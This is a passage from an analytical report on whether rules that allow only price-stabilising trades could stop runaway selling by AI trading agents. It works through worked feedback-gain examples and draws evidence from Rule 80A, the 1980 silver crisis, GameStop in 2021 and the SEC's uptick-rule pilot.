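The formal test measures distance from a reference level, which is the previous day's close in both the New York and Korean rules. News can make that level obsolete within seconds. The rule then stops agents that are correcting the price, as it would have in Ross and colleagues' simulation. If the news is bad, the rule holds the price up, and anyone who buys during that time overpays.

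But selling after true news can also push a price too low, as the agents' sales did in the simulations of *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. Investors who sold near the bottom lost more than those who held on. Suppose a share closes at 100, bad news lowers its true value to 85, and unrestricted selling would carry the price down to 75. A rule that takes effect at 90 would block both the justified fall from 90 to 85 and the unjustified fall from 85 to 75.

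South Korea had two such days in one week. On 28 October 2026, the exchange suspended program buying after the chipmaker SK hynix reported record revenue and operating profit (The Korea Times, *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise*, 2026). Two days later, it suspended program selling after Alphabet's shares fell more than 12 percent overnight because its revenue missed expectations (The Korea Times, *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). Both price moves followed real information, but nobody could have known within five minutes how much of either was justified. Im points out that the mechanism alone makes it hard to tell a genuine risk of disruption from a temporary price adjustment (*Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, 2026).

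A reference level that follows recent prices would eventually let the share reach 85, but it would also fall with the price in a runaway decline. A short restriction limits the harm from a mistake, but it gives less protection when the decline is a runaway.

### Delayed effects

An action that would dampen a deviation when an agent chooses it may amplify one by the time it takes effect. If a queue goes from long to short and back every ten minutes, an action with a five-minute delay takes effect when the queue is on the other side of its normal length. Large trades have a similar problem because institutions carry them out in small pieces over hours. A sell order that starts when the price is 110 may still be running when the price has dropped to 90.

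Engineers call one form of this lag the relative degree. In *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026), it is roughly the number of times you have to differentiate a safety condition before the agents' inputs appear in it. A limit on a car's speed has a relative degree of 1 because the accelerator changes speed directly, while a limit on its position has a relative degree of 2 because the accelerator changes position only through speed. A test of the immediate effect on position would therefore approve every press of the accelerator, even one that causes the car to hit a wall.

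When an order is split into small pieces, the remedy is to test each piece as it reaches the market. An action that cannot be recalled must be tested against a forecast of the state at the time it takes effect, so the test is only as reliable as the forecast.

A restriction can itself create delay. The Korean exchange holds suspended orders for five minutes and then executes them in the order it received them. Some critics quoted by Lee expect the accumulated orders to cause a new burst of volatility. According to the Korea Exchange, traders on KOSDAQ, the country's secondary market, cannot cancel or correct held orders during the suspension. Cancelling a sell order in a falling market is a dampening action, so the rule blocks an action it should allow.

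### When direction is decidable

The test works best with a single aggregate state that everyone can measure. Measuring it can be hard even for one share. The old uptick rule compared each short sale with the last sale price, but by 2010 US shares traded on more than 30 venues, which had up to 90 seconds to report a trade. The reported sequence of prices therefore did not reliably match the real one. D. E. Shaw explains that regulators chose the current best bid for Rule 201 partly because it gives trading venues a clear threshold to apply. An exchange's computer can compare an order's price with the best bid almost instantly.

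Tests that depend on an agent's reasons are much slower to apply than direction tests, which can use only the order and the state of the market. Specialists once had to show that each of their trades was reasonably necessary for an orderly market, and in 2006 the SEC called this trade-by-trade standard unworkable at modern speeds and volumes. AI agents would make such a standard even harder to apply.

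An action must also take effect before the state can reverse, and it must push the state in the same direction whatever other agents do. Ordinary buying and selling of a single stock on an exchange meets both conditions fairly well. Withdrawing bids does not, and neither does arbitrage between markets unless the rule specifies which price it protects.

The reference level is the weakest part of a direction-restricted rule in financial markets, because traders are still trying to find out what the right price is. A power grid has a target frequency that its operators know in advance, so applying a rule there would not require guessing whether a departure from the target was justified.

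## When such a rule would stop a runaway

A rule that covers too little of the selling cannot stop a runaway, even if its direction test is always right. The loop gain κ gives a rough estimate of how much selling the rule must cover, how far the price will fall anyway, and when the rule does harm. Except where a source is named, the calculations here are illustrations rather than published results, and they use the linear model, in which each move causes another κ times its size.

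### How much selling the rule must block

Let c be the rule's coverage, the share of the agents' amplifying response that it actually reaches. Past the threshold only the uncovered part of that response goes ahead, so the gain drops from κ to κ(1 − c). The moves shrink only if this is below 1, which requires

$$c>1-\frac{1}{\kappa}$$

At a κ of 1.5, the rule must cover more than a third of the response, and at a κ of 3, more than two thirds. Coverage, c, measures the share of trading rather than the number of agents, so if a rule binds 90 percent of agents but the other 10 percent do half the selling, c is only 0.5.

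Some of the blocked selling will also return by another route, such as sales of index futures instead of shares. If a fraction s of it returns, coverage falls to c(1 − s). Suppose κ is 3 and the rule covers 90 percent of the response. If 20 percent of the blocked selling returns, the gain is 3 × (1 − 0.72), or 0.84, and the cascade ends, but at 30 percent the gain is 1.11 and the cascade continues. The threshold is about 26 percent. Even complete coverage would fail at this κ if a third of the blocked selling returned.

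Buying by other agents makes the task easier, because κ is a net figure. Suppose that after each 1 percent fall, some agents sell enough to lower the price by 4 percent and others buy enough to raise it by 2.5 percent. The net gain is 1.5, as before, but a direction-restricted rule has to block only a little over an eighth of the selling, since the buying continues. A limit that cut all orders in the same proportion would have to cut them by more than a third. The advantage of a directional rule therefore depends on how many agents buy during a fall.

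Gains of 1.5 or 3 are probably too high for a large stock market. In Kohli's simulations, the estimated gain reached only 0.06 even when price impact was linear, every agent ran automatic risk rules and agents held 20 percent of the market. Kohli's model moves in daily steps, so it can't show feedback that repeats many times within a day, and faster agents might produce a higher gain. Still, the rule would more often shrink a multiplied shock than prevent an endless one.

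### How far the price falls anyway

Suppose κ is 1.5, the first fall is 1 percent, and the rule takes effect at 5 percent. The next moves are 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 percentage points, so the total fall goes from 1 to 2.5, 4.75 and 8.125 percent. If the rule then covers 80 percent of the response, the gain drops to 0.3 and the remaining moves add

$$3.375\times\frac{0.3}{1-0.3}\approx 1.45$$

The fall ends near 9.6 percent. Without the rule, it would have reached 13 percent in the next round and 49 percent three rounds later. So the rule stops the cascade, but only after the fall has reached almost twice the rule's threshold.

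Most of this overshoot comes from the fourth round of selling, which began while the price was still inside the threshold. An exchange can avoid much of it by checking each order on arrival instead of once a round. If covered and uncovered orders arrive evenly mixed, the first part of the fourth round deepens the fall from 4.75 to 5 percent. The rule then blocks 80 percent of the rest, and the fall ends at 6 percent.

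| Coverage | Gain past the threshold | Final fall, rule checked once a round | Final fall, rule checked at each order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.05 | No limit | No limit |
| 40% | 0.90 | 38.5% | 26.0% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 18.3% | 12.0% |
| 60% | 0.60 | 13.2% | 8.5% |
| 80% | 0.30 | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| 100% | 0 | 8.1% | 5.0% |

Coverage of 40 percent satisfies the condition, but the price still falls by at least 26 percent. The condition is only a minimum, and a rule worth adopting needs a gain well below 1.

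By the same arithmetic, the rule could reduce a cascade that would end by itself. With a κ of 0.8, a 2 percent shock grows to 10 percent. A rule that is checked once a round, takes effect at 5 percent and covers 80 percent of the response would end the fall near 6.1 percent.

### Selling before the threshold

Agents that know where the threshold is may hurry to sell before the price reaches it. Suppose κ is 0.8 and the rule takes effect at 6 percent. A 1 percent shock would lead to a total fall of 5 percent, which is too small to trigger the rule. But if fear of the restriction raises κ to 1.1, the total fall goes 1, 2.1, 3.3, 4.6 and 6.1 percent, which crosses the threshold. If κ then returns to 0.8 because there is no longer a restriction to anticipate, and the rule covers 80 percent of the response, the fall ends near 6.4 percent. The rule works as designed once it is in force, but the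 price still falls further than the 5 percent it would have fallen without the rule.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derive this magnet effect for market-wide trading pauses, and their model's predictions broadly fit data on US index futures. Investors who can't sell during a pause bear more risk from any news that arrives in the meantime, so they want to hold fewer shares when a pause looks likely. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, explains that new buyers will take those shares only at a lower price, which brings the pause closer.

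A direction-restricted rule gives covered sellers much the same reason to hurry. The effect should be weaker if many shareholders are not covered by the rule, because they can still sell after it takes effect. A restriction on short sales alone leaves owners free to sell. An agent will hurry only if it takes the threshold into account. A program that follows a fixed volatility target doesn't, but a planning agent like those of Dou, Goldstein and Ji might learn to. A rule that worked well on simple programs could therefore work less well on their successors.

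The obvious remedy is to set the threshold far from ordinary prices. Hui Chen, one of the model's authors, recommends choosing it relative to the volatility that normal news causes, because a tight threshold keeps the market close to a pause much of the time. *Price dynamics with circuit breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2024) finds, in a model of trading halts, that a trigger based on volatility instead of the price level reduces the rise in volatility before a halt. A direction-restricted rule could use such a trigger, but it would still need a reference level, because volatility doesn't show which way the price has moved.

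A distant threshold also has a drawback, which is that it allows a larger overshoot. The overshoot is roughly proportional to the size of the last move before the rule takes effect, and moves get larger as a runaway continues.

### Corrections based on old information

A duty to dampen can fail in a different way. Let x(t) be the distance from the reference level in round t, and suppose agents must together correct a fraction d of it in each round. If they know the current distance, the next one is (1 − d)x(t), which dies out for any d between 0 and 2. If their information is one round old, the next distance is

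$$x(t+1)=x(t)-d\,x(t-1)$$

Solutions of the form λᵗ satisfy λ² − λ + d = 0, and the distance dies out only if both roots lie inside the unit circle, meaning that their absolute values are below 1. Lawson and Braverman (2022), in *Optimality and Sustainability of Delayed Impulsive Harvesting*, give the general test for equations like this, which they need because fishing quotas often rest on out-of-date counts of the fish. Here the test requires d to be below 1, so one round of delay halves the safe limit. For a delay of k rounds, where k is 2 or more, the limit is

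$$d<2\cos\!\left(\frac{k\pi}{2k+1}\right)$$

This is 0.62 for two rounds and only 0.15 for ten.

If a price has been 10 points below its reference level for two rounds and d is 1.2, agents with current information would push it to 2 points above, then 0.4 below, and the error would soon vanish. With a delay of one round, the price swings to 14 points above, then 19 below, then almost 26 above, even though every agent is obeying an instruction to bring it back.

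Whether agents overcorrect depends on the population's total correction, so a duty to act has to divide a fixed amount of correction among the agents, and somebody has to know how many there are. A ban on amplifying actions doesn't force any agent to trade, although agents that choose to correct the price using old information can still overcorrect.

### Lifting the restriction

The rule blocks the agents' response without changing what they want to do, so the gain returns to κ when the rule ends. In the example with a κ of 1.5 and a rule checked once a round, the blocked sales would have moved the price by about 5.8 percentage points. If the agents still want to make those sales and make them all at once when the rule ends, the shock will be nearly six times as large as the one that began the cascade.

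A stable price is thus weak evidence that the restriction can be lifted safely, because the restriction may be keeping the price stable. Better evidence would be that the reasons for selling have gone, for example that measured volatility has dropped below the level at which the agents' risk rules trigger selling. Releasing agents in small groups would also help, because each group's selling would show how strongly the rest are likely to react. Neither method works well if the restriction always ends after a fixed number of minutes.

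Unfilled orders can also slow a recovery while the rule is still in force. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (Mizuta and Yagi, 2023) simulates this with 1,000 traders who combine a view of the share's value, a trend and some randomness. The share is worth 10,000 throughout. For 30,000 time steps, each order has a 15 percent chance of turning into a mistaken sale at the best bid, and once the price falls far enough, the traders' stop-loss sales push it down further.

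One study compared a price limit and a circuit breaker with the same settings. The price limit raises any sell order that is too far below an earlier price to the lowest permitted price. The circuit breaker temporarily stops everyone from placing or cancelling orders once the price has fallen that far. With a permitted fall of 100 points over 10,000 steps, the average maximum fall was 315 points under either safeguard, compared with 2,054 points when the settings were too loose to have an effect.

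When the researchers tightened the price limit to 20 points over 2,000 steps, which permits the same speed of fall, the price fell by an average of 302 points, compared with 207 under the circuit breaker. Unfilled orders in the model lapse after 10,000 steps. The limit moved down several times within that period, and at each level it left sell orders that later buyers had to fill before the price could rise. In a variant where the exchange cancelled orders beyond the limit, the average fall was within 3 points of the circuit breaker's.

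Mizuta and Yagi doubt that cancellation would help in a real market, because traders would place their orders at the limit. An outright ban on covered agents' sales would prevent that, but a passive-only rule such as Rule 201 would still let short sellers place orders just above the best bid.

In the simulation, the price fell by about 0.052 points per step without an effective safeguard. Both safeguards worked when they permitted a slower fall than this, but a price limit that permitted 200 points over 1,000 steps, or 0.2 per step, did nothing useful. A reference level that follows recent prices can therefore stop a runaway only if it moves more slowly than the runaway does. The simulation favours the safeguards by assuming that falls come from mistaken orders in a single share, so the old price is always the right one, and that traders never rush to sell ahead of the threshold.

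### Finding someone to buy

Blocking sales can stop a fall, but nothing in the linear model then brings the price back. A recovery needs buyers, and the rule allows buying but does not require it. In the example with 80 percent coverage, the price stays 9.6 percent down.

It may even discourage some of them, since covered agents, like market makers under a full ban on selling, could not resell what they had bought. Oriol and Veryzhenko (2015), in *Market structure or traders' behaviour?*, simulated a flash crash, a very fast fall and recovery in prices, by submitting a sell order 20 times the usual size. In their simulation, a short-sale restriction modelled on Rule 201 reduced short-term volatility, but also trading volume and the number of shares on offer or wanted near the current price.

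Thin trading raises κ because each sale moves the price further. Suppose κ starts at 1.5. With 50 percent coverage, the gain past the threshold returns to 1 once each sale moves the price a third further than before. With 80 percent coverage, each sale would have to move the price more than three times as far as before. A regulator should therefore choose the coverage for a crash, when many of the usual buyers have withdrawn.

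An exchange can bring buyers and sellers together with a call auction, collecting orders for a period and then matching them all at a single price. *Market Microstructure Design and Flash Crashes* used simulations to compare call auctions with temporary trading shutdowns and minimum times for which orders must stay in place. The call auction was the most effective at restoring both the price and the supply of waiting orders. It might suit the end of a restriction, since held-back sales would meet the available buyers all at once instead of hitting the best bids one after another. But an auction can't create demand either, and if too few buyers turn up, the single price will be low.

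### When traders adapt

So far κ has been a fixed number, but traders change their methods when a rule makes some methods less profitable. Dercole and Radi (2014) model this switching in *Does the "uptick rule" stabilize the stock market?* In their model, fundamentalists expect the price to return to the share's true value, and pay for the research behind that view. Chartists expect any gap between price and value to widen. After each period, traders move towards whichever method has earned more recently, at a speed set by a parameter β.

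A trader's desired holding is

$$z=\frac{f-Rx}{a\sigma^2}+s$$

where x is the current gap between price and value, f is the gap the trader expects next, R is 1 plus the interest rate on cash, aσ² reflects the trader's dislike of risk and the size of that risk, and s is the number of existing shares per trader. A negative z is a short position. The modelled uptick rule sets any negative z to zero unless the last price change was a rise. This increases total demand, so for the same past prices and the same mix of traders, the price is higher than it would be without the rule.

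When the share's price is below its true value, the short sellers are chartists who expect it to fall further. The rule blocks them, so the price falls less, and fundamentalists earn more and grow in number, as the rule's designers wanted.

The roles are reversed when the price is above the true value. Fundamentalists sell short because the share is too expensive, and their selling limits the bubble. As soon as the price turns down, the rule stops them from selling short, and the price starts to rise again. In simulations, this happened several times during a single bubble, and the rule made bubbles larger but less frequent. In an earlier artificial market, Mizuta, Izumi and colleagues (2013) also found that short-selling restrictions and an uptick rule kept the price from falling below its true value after a bubble burst, but held it above that value. Ordinary price limits did not have this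 drawback.

The larger bubbles arise partly because the uptick rule depends on the direction of the last price change. It blocks short sales whenever the price has just slipped, even if the share is still far too expensive. A rule based on distance from the true value would have allowed the fundamentalists' sales, but Dercole and Radi point out that this value is hard to determine in a real market. They suggest restricting short sales only after sharp, sudden falls, as Rule 201 does. This would leave fundamentalists free to sell during most of a bubble's rise.

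The result also depends on how the trend-followers forecast. Dercole and Radi ran the model again with traders who extrapolate the recent rate of change but distrust extreme rates. When β was moderate, the rule now reduced swings in both directions, because an unusually high price made these traders less willing to bet on a further rise.

The benefit faded in both versions when β was high. Traders then switch methods so fast that almost all of them use the same one at any moment. Together they own all the existing shares, so their average holding has to be positive, and the typical trader has no short position for the rule to block. The price can still swing widely as traders switch methods together.

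A short-sale rule covers little of the response when traders are nearly identical, because they can also drive a price down by selling shares they already own or by lowering their bids. AI agents that run on the same few models and all update quickly could come close to this case. A rule for them would have to cover ordinary sales as well as short ones, which would make it far more intrusive than an uptick rule and give every owner a reason to sell early.

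## Market rules that allowed only stabilising trades

Models can't determine how much of the selling a rule would affect, because that depends on how real traders respond. Exchanges and brokers have tried several related rules. The closest precedent for a rule on AI agents is the New York Stock Exchange's Rule 80A, as it stood from 1990 to 2007. A move in a whole index triggered the rule, which restricted one class of program traders in both rising and falling markets.

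### How Rule 80A worked

The exchange adopted its first version of Rule 80A in 1988, after the 1987 crash. Share prices plunged again on 13 October 1989, and many people blamed program trading. In February 1990 the exchange proposed that index arbitrageurs trade only in a "stabilizing manner" on volatile days. Most comment letters opposed the plan, according to WatersTechnology's *Proposed Curbs On Programs Meet Opposition*. The exchange adopted it anyway that July for a one-year trial, and it became permanent in 1991.

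Once the Dow Jones index had fallen 50 points, arbitrageurs had to mark their sell orders "sell plus". After a 50-point rise, they had to mark their buy orders "buy minus". The restriction lasted until the end of the day unless the index recovered. The exact definitions are in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2007).

Suppose prices move in steps of one cent, and a share trades at $40.05 and then at $40.00. Because the last change was a fall, a sell-plus order must get at least one cent more than the last price, so it cannot execute until a buyer will pay $40.01. After a trade at $40.01, the last change is a rise, so further sell-plus orders can also execute at $40.01. If another seller takes the price back to $40.00, sell-plus orders again cannot execute below $40.01. A buy-minus order works the other way round. If the share has just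 risen from $40.00 to $40.05, the arbitrageur can pay at most $40.04.

A sell-plus order can therefore never be the trade that lowers the price. But it can still slow a recovery, as can the passive short sales that Rule 201 allows, so "stabilising" here is a weaker condition than dampening.

The trigger was also a poor match for the shares that the rule restricted, because it depended on the 30-member Dow while the restriction covered the S&P 500. When the Dow reached its 50-point mark in the early 1990s, the S&P 500 had moved anywhere from 3.43 to 8.62 points. The 2 percent trigger and 1 percent release of 1999 still used the Dow. In 2005 the exchange switched to its own Composite Index, which it considered a better guide to S&P 500 shares. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange, Inc.; Order Approving Proposed Rule Change* (2005) allowed the switch partly because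 the rule had so little effect on other markets.

By then the restriction seldom applied. It took effect once in 2004 and 2005 combined, and 15 times in 2007 before the exchange dropped it that autumn. The exchange thought the rule did not affect volatility and singled out one trading strategy when many others now existed.

### What the rule changed

*Another Day, Another Collar* (Overdahl and McMillan, 1997), from the US bank regulator the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is the most detailed evaluation. It compares 39 occasions between August 1990 and December 1993 when the restriction took effect in the middle of the trading day with 27 days between October 1986 and July 1990, before the rule existed, when the Dow moved 50 points. The table gives the average value, in millions of dollars, of arbitrage trades in the direction that the rule restricted, for the 90 minutes before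 and after the Dow's move reached 50 points.

| Trades | With the rule, before | With the rule, after | Without the rule, before | Without the rule, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in a falling market | 123.7 | 44.8 | 99.9 | 130.3 |
| – by firms for themselves | 98.2 | 42.9 | 65.9 | 67.5 |
| – by firms for clients | 25.5 | 1.8 | 34.0 | 62.8 |
| Purchases in a rising market | 162.2 | 43.6 | 133.2 | 127.4 |
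| – by firms for themselves | 127.5 | 41.9 | 52.2 | 50.5 |
| – by firms for clients | 34.7 | 0.6 | 81.1 | 76.9 |

After a 50-point fall, arbitrage sales grew by 30 percent without the rule and dropped by 64 percent with it. That drop left sales at 28 percent of the level that the comparison days would predict. The figure for purchases is also 28 percent.

Nearly all the clear evidence comes from trades for clients, which almost disappeared after the trigger. Firms' trading for themselves also fell sharply, but it had been unusually high before the trigger and afterwards was not significantly below the level on comparison days. Overdahl and McMillan suggest that some large firms were already sending price-sensitive orders to avoid accidentally breaking the exchange's rule on short sales.

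Restricting arbitrage could have let share prices drift away from index futures. Overdahl and McMillan estimated how much of any gap the share index closed each minute. On days with the rule, this dropped from 13.1 percent before the trigger to 7.3 percent after it, while on comparison days it barely changed, from 10.9 to 10.4 percent. Gaps therefore still closed under the restriction, but more slowly. If the index closed the same fraction of the remaining gap each minute and nothing else moved, a gap would take about nine minutes to halve, instead of five.

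Trading costs hardly changed. After a 50-point fall, the average gap between bid and ask prices rose from 0.96 to 1.00 percent of the share price with the rule, and from 0.82 to 0.88 percent without it. Bid and ask data were missing for 19 of the 39 occasions.

The result most favourable to the rule is that, after a 50-point fall, the minute-to-minute volatility of the share index dropped by about a third with the rule but rose by more than a quarter without it. But successive one-minute changes also became more likely to go in the same direction, so the index may have made much the same move in smaller steps. Volatility in the futures market did not change significantly.

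The data also provide little evidence about whether the rule could stop a runaway move, because none occurred. With or without the rule, the index went slightly further in the same direction after the 50-point mark and then levelled off. Overdahl and McMillan set aside the popular claim that Rule 80A had prevented crashes, because they could not turn it into a testable hypothesis.

The limited evidence from a steeper fall concerns a different part of Rule 80A, the exchange's own sidecar. Until 1999, the sidecar held program orders for five minutes after S&P 500 futures had fallen 12 points. The SEC noted that it had no discernible effect on the market's decline on 27 October 1997. The exchange had also found that traders sent few program orders while a sidecar was in force.

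### Why restricting arbitrage did so little

One aim attributed to Rule 80A was to stop volatility in futures from spreading to shares. Ergun (2009), in *NYSE Rule 80A restrictions on index arbitrage and market linkage*, tested whether returns and volatility in each market predicted those in the other, and judged the rule ineffective at separating the two markets. Futures prices tended to move first, but volatility in each market helped to predict volatility in the other, which doesn't fit the idea that volatility spread systematically from futures to shares.

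Overdahl and McMillan describe two ways for information to reach share prices without arbitrage. The exchange's specialists could watch the futures market and lower their quotes as soon as futures fell. Investors who wanted to sell could also choose the market with the better price, so they sold shares if shares looked expensive compared with futures.

The rule therefore blocked most of the trades it targeted, but it probably covered little of the response that moved share prices. A specialist who lowers a bid places no order that a sell-plus test could catch, and neither would an AI market maker. The number of blocked orders is a poor measure of success, and a better one is how much the rule reduces price movement after a shock.

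But index arbitrage is an unusual target for such a rule, because it mostly passes on price changes that began elsewhere. An arbitrageur sells shares because futures are already cheaper, so blocking the sale closes only one route for selling pressure. Portfolio insurers in 1987 sold because prices had fallen, and blocking their sales would have removed a source of that pressure. Rule 80A shows that an exchange can run a directional restriction on program traders for 17 years without obvious damage, but it is much weaker evidence that such a rule would work against agents that drive a runaway themselves.

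### Silver in January 1980

Some emergency rules have let traders close existing positions but not open new ones. If a price is soaring because newcomers are buying, a closing-only rule acts much like a direction-restricted one, though this can change when the price starts to fall.

The SEC's *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982) describes the best-known case. Silver cost less than 10 dollars an ounce before August 1979. Members of the Hunt family, heirs to a Texas oil fortune, were buying heavily, and by the end of 1979 they and related companies held more than 195 million ounces. About half of this was in futures contracts, which required only a small deposit, called margin. On 17 January 1980 the price passed 50 dollars.

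On 21 January Comex, a New York futures exchange, limited silver trading to liquidation. The Chicago Board of Trade did the same the next day for contracts due by March. There was no preset price threshold. According to Reason's *Money*, the official reason was that large speculators threatened to create a shortage of deliverable silver.

Traders who had contracts to buy silver could now sell them, and traders who had contracts to deliver it could close their positions by buying. Businesses could still hedge. New speculative buyers could not enter, which would restrain a rising price. But every sale of a futures contract needs a buyer, and once silver was falling, the rule also kept out anyone who thought it had become cheap. A direction-restricted rule that used the previous day's close as its reference level would have let those buyers in.

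The price fell by about 10 dollars on 22 January, to 34. For the next six weeks it mostly stayed between 31 and 38.50. Then it collapsed from 29.75 dollars on 10 March to 10.80 on 27 March.

The timing suggests that the closing-only rule contributed to the January fall, but it was not the only cause. The exchanges had also raised margins steeply and limited the size of positions. High prices had cut industrial demand and led owners of silver to sell. Early in February, Comex doubled the margin on positions as large as the Hunts' at some brokers, from $30,000 to $60,000 per contract.

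The March collapse is harder to attribute to the rule, which was already seven weeks old. By then the Hunts were running out of cash. At the start of the year, their main accounts held futures on about 97 million ounces, so each one-dollar fall in the price per ounce meant they had to pay about 97 million dollars immediately. Their silver-related borrowing rose from 522 million dollars in mid-January to 1.4 billion in late March, when they stopped paying their brokers. The brokers sold most of the Hunts' futures on 27 and 28 March, after most of the fall in price.

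Under a separate restriction, Comex let the price of later-dated contracts fall by only one dollar a day for much of March, while contracts for the current month could fall freely. By 27 March the quoted prices of later contracts were on average 13.26 dollars too high, and nobody would trade at them. Brokers still used these quotes to value the Hunts' accounts, so some accounts deep in deficit appeared sound. Any rule that uses a price as its aggregate state faces this risk, because restricting trade can make the price unreliable.

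The fairness of the Comex rule was disputed from the start. Reason magazine asked whether the Hunts' buying had forced the exchange to prevent manipulation, or whether traders with an interest in cheaper silver had manipulated the price downwards. US regulators accused the Hunts of manipulation in 1985, which they called baseless (Los Angeles Times' *Hunt Brothers Accused of Manipulating Silver Futures in ’79 and ’80*). Nelson Bunker Hunt later settled, accepting a record penalty and a ban from commodity trading (Los Angeles Times' *$10-Million Fine Levied on Nelson Bunker Hunt* (1989)). The settlement makes it more plausible that there was manipulation for the exchange to stop, but it is not evidence that the exchange's remedy was impartial.

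### GameStop in January 2021

Forty-one years later, several stockbrokers allowed customers only to close existing positions in GameStop, a struggling video-game retailer. Small investors had been urging one another on Reddit to buy the shares, which many professional investors had sold short. The shares closed at 18.84 dollars at the end of 2020, 65.01 on 22 January 2021 and 347.51 on 27 January (Jones, Reed and Waller, 2021, *When Brokerages Restrict Retail Investors, Does the Game Stop?*).

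Before trading opened on 28 January, the trading app Robinhood stopped its customers from buying GameStop and several other shares but still let them sell. GameStop closed that day at $193.60, down 44.3 percent. Robinhood allowed limited purchases from the next day, at one point capping GameStop at five shares per customer, and removed its last limits by 5 February.

Robinhood acted because it was short of collateral, not because the price had crossed a threshold. A clearinghouse guarantees share trades until they settle, and requires deposits from brokers in the meantime. According to the House Financial Services Committee, Robinhood received an automated notice early on 28 January that its deposit was about 3 billion dollars too small. The clearinghouse then waived the largest part of the demand. The committee's staff concluded in 2022 that Robinhood would have defaulted without the waiver.

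Another firm, Apex, restricted trading that day partly because of a data error. One of its clients had bought and sold about $385 million of shares in the cinema chain AMC within a second. The sale was waiting for manual approval, so only the purchase counted, and Apex expected a demand for more than $1 billion. Once staff approved the sale, most of the calculated risk disappeared. An automatic rule for AI agents could similarly impose restrictions in error if it relied on incomplete records.

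Brokers with plenty of money also imposed limits, though these differed. Interactive Brokers had about 4.4 billion dollars of spare capital against a deposit requirement of 1.3 billion, but still made some shares closing-only for about nine hours, citing wild price swings. Charles Schwab and TD Ameritrade allowed ordinary purchases but refused short sales in most of the shares they restricted, which in a soaring market blocks trades that could dampen the rise.

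Whether Robinhood was right to block purchases rather than sales depends on the reference price. At $193.60, GameStop was still far above its price of four weeks earlier, $18.84, so by that measure purchases were amplifying and the ban was correct. But the price was also far below the previous day's close, which Rule 80A would have used as its reference. Measured from there, purchases were dampening and Robinhood was allowing only sales, which were amplifying.

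Jones and colleagues studied 38 shares that faced trading limits or higher margins. In the first two hours of trading limits, prices fell by an average of 13.5 percent relative to the market. After five days they were down about 52 percent, although this estimate is statistically weak. Prices had not moved significantly in the hour before the first restriction, which is evidence that the limits caused much of the immediate fall.

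Brokers restricted the shares that had become most volatile, and these might have fallen anyway. Jones and colleagues therefore estimated how much each share had added to Robinhood's collateral bill and used that to predict which shares the broker would restrict. The estimated effect was similar. But a share's contribution to the bill depends on its recent price, volatility and trading volume, so even with their adjustment for recent volatility, the method may not fully separate the effect of a restriction from that of a bubble about to burst.

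Brokers were also raising margins, some trading apps had outages, and trading in GameStop paused automatically 40 times over six days in January. The SEC's staff report of October 2021 found that short sellers buying back shares made up only a small fraction of purchases, and that "positive sentiment" had sustained the rise (Fox Business' *SEC says GameStop meme stock frenzy fueled by ‘investor sentiment’*). Such sentiment can fade without any trading restriction. If short sellers had been the main buyers, a closing-only limit would not have stopped them, because buying back a borrowed share closes a position.

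Prices did not rebound when brokers lifted the limits. This is some evidence that they had not fallen far too low, since buyers who thought the shares were too cheap were free to return, but the interruption may also have ended the craze. While the limits were in place, some of the demand moved to options. Trading in options on the shares that Robinhood restricted rose by roughly 32 percent, and Jones and colleagues found that buyers overpaid for them.

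The main complaint about fairness was that the limits applied to only some traders. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez objected that small investors could not buy while hedge funds traded freely (PYMNTS's *GameStop*). Robinhood blamed its clearinghouse. The SEC's staff confirmed that clearinghouses had demanded billions of dollars in extra margin, but were less definite about whether hedge funds had pressured Robinhood (InvestmentNews' *SEC GameStop report backs Gensler push to toughen rules*). Applying a closing-only rule to everyone would answer this complaint, but it would repeat the problem with the Comex rule, which left would-be sellers with very few permitted buyers.

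## Uptick rules and what their trials showed

Uptick rules are a narrow kind of direction-restricted rule because they restrict only short sales. Owners can still sell at any price, and everyone can still buy. But the best evidence on direction-restricted rules comes from uptick rules, because the SEC once lifted its uptick rule for about 1,000 stocks and kept it for similar ones.

### The tick test of 1938

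US share prices fell sharply in the autumn of 1937. The SEC examined trading in 20 stocks, found that short sales made up a significant part of the trading during the decline, and in January 1938 adopted Rule 10a-1, the tick test. The original version banned short sales at or below the last trade price. From 1939 the rule also allowed short sales at the last price if the most recent price change was a rise. That version lasted until 2007. The SEC's *Economic Analysis of the Short Sale Price Restrictions Under the Regulation SHO* (2007) recounts this history.

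Suppose prices move in steps of one cent, and a share trades at $20.00 and then at the prices in the table.

| Trade price | Type of tick | Lowest price for the next short sale |
|---|---|---|
| $20.05 | Plus: higher than the last trade | $20.05 |
| $20.05 | Zero-plus: unchanged, and the last change was a rise | $20.05 |
| $20.02 | Minus: lower than the last trade | $20.03 |
| $20.02 | Zero-minus: unchanged, and the last change was a fall | $20.03 |
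| $20.03 | Plus | $20.03 |

A short sale had to be made on a plus or zero-plus tick, the same condition that Rule 80A later set for index arbitrageurs' sales on volatile days. The tick test applied to nearly all short sales of exchange-listed shares, whatever the market was doing.

In practice, most short sellers had to wait for a buyer. Diether, Lee and Werner (2007), in *It's SHO Time!*, give the example of a share that has just risen to $28.05 while the best bid is $28.00. A short seller could not accept that bid, so the exchange's software turned an order to sell immediately into an offer at $28.05.

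The test did not separate falling markets from rising ones very well. Even in a steep fall, a share's price often rises by a cent between two drops, and each small rise allowed short sales. In 1963 the SEC concluded that the rule was failing, because short sellers had traded heavily in some leading shares before and during the market break of 28 May 1962. The rule was also meant to leave short selling relatively free in a rising market, but research from the 1990s that the SEC cites found that short sellers could accept the best bid less than 15 percent of the time even when a share had risen.

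### A trial on 1,000 shares

To find out whether the test was worth keeping, the SEC took the Russell 3000, an index of roughly the 3,000 largest US companies. It sorted the shares by exchange and then by the value of their daily trading, and picked every third one for a pilot. From 2 May 2005, short sellers could sell the pilot shares at any price, while the old rules still applied to the other shares, which served as controls. This selection was not strictly random, but the two groups were very similar before the pilot began.

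The SEC's economists compared the groups over the first six months. In pilot stocks listed on the New York and American exchanges, short sales rose from 24.4 to 26.3 percent of trading, while the percentage barely changed in the control group. The number of shares sold short and not yet bought back did not differ between the groups, possibly because the extra short sellers closed their positions within the day.

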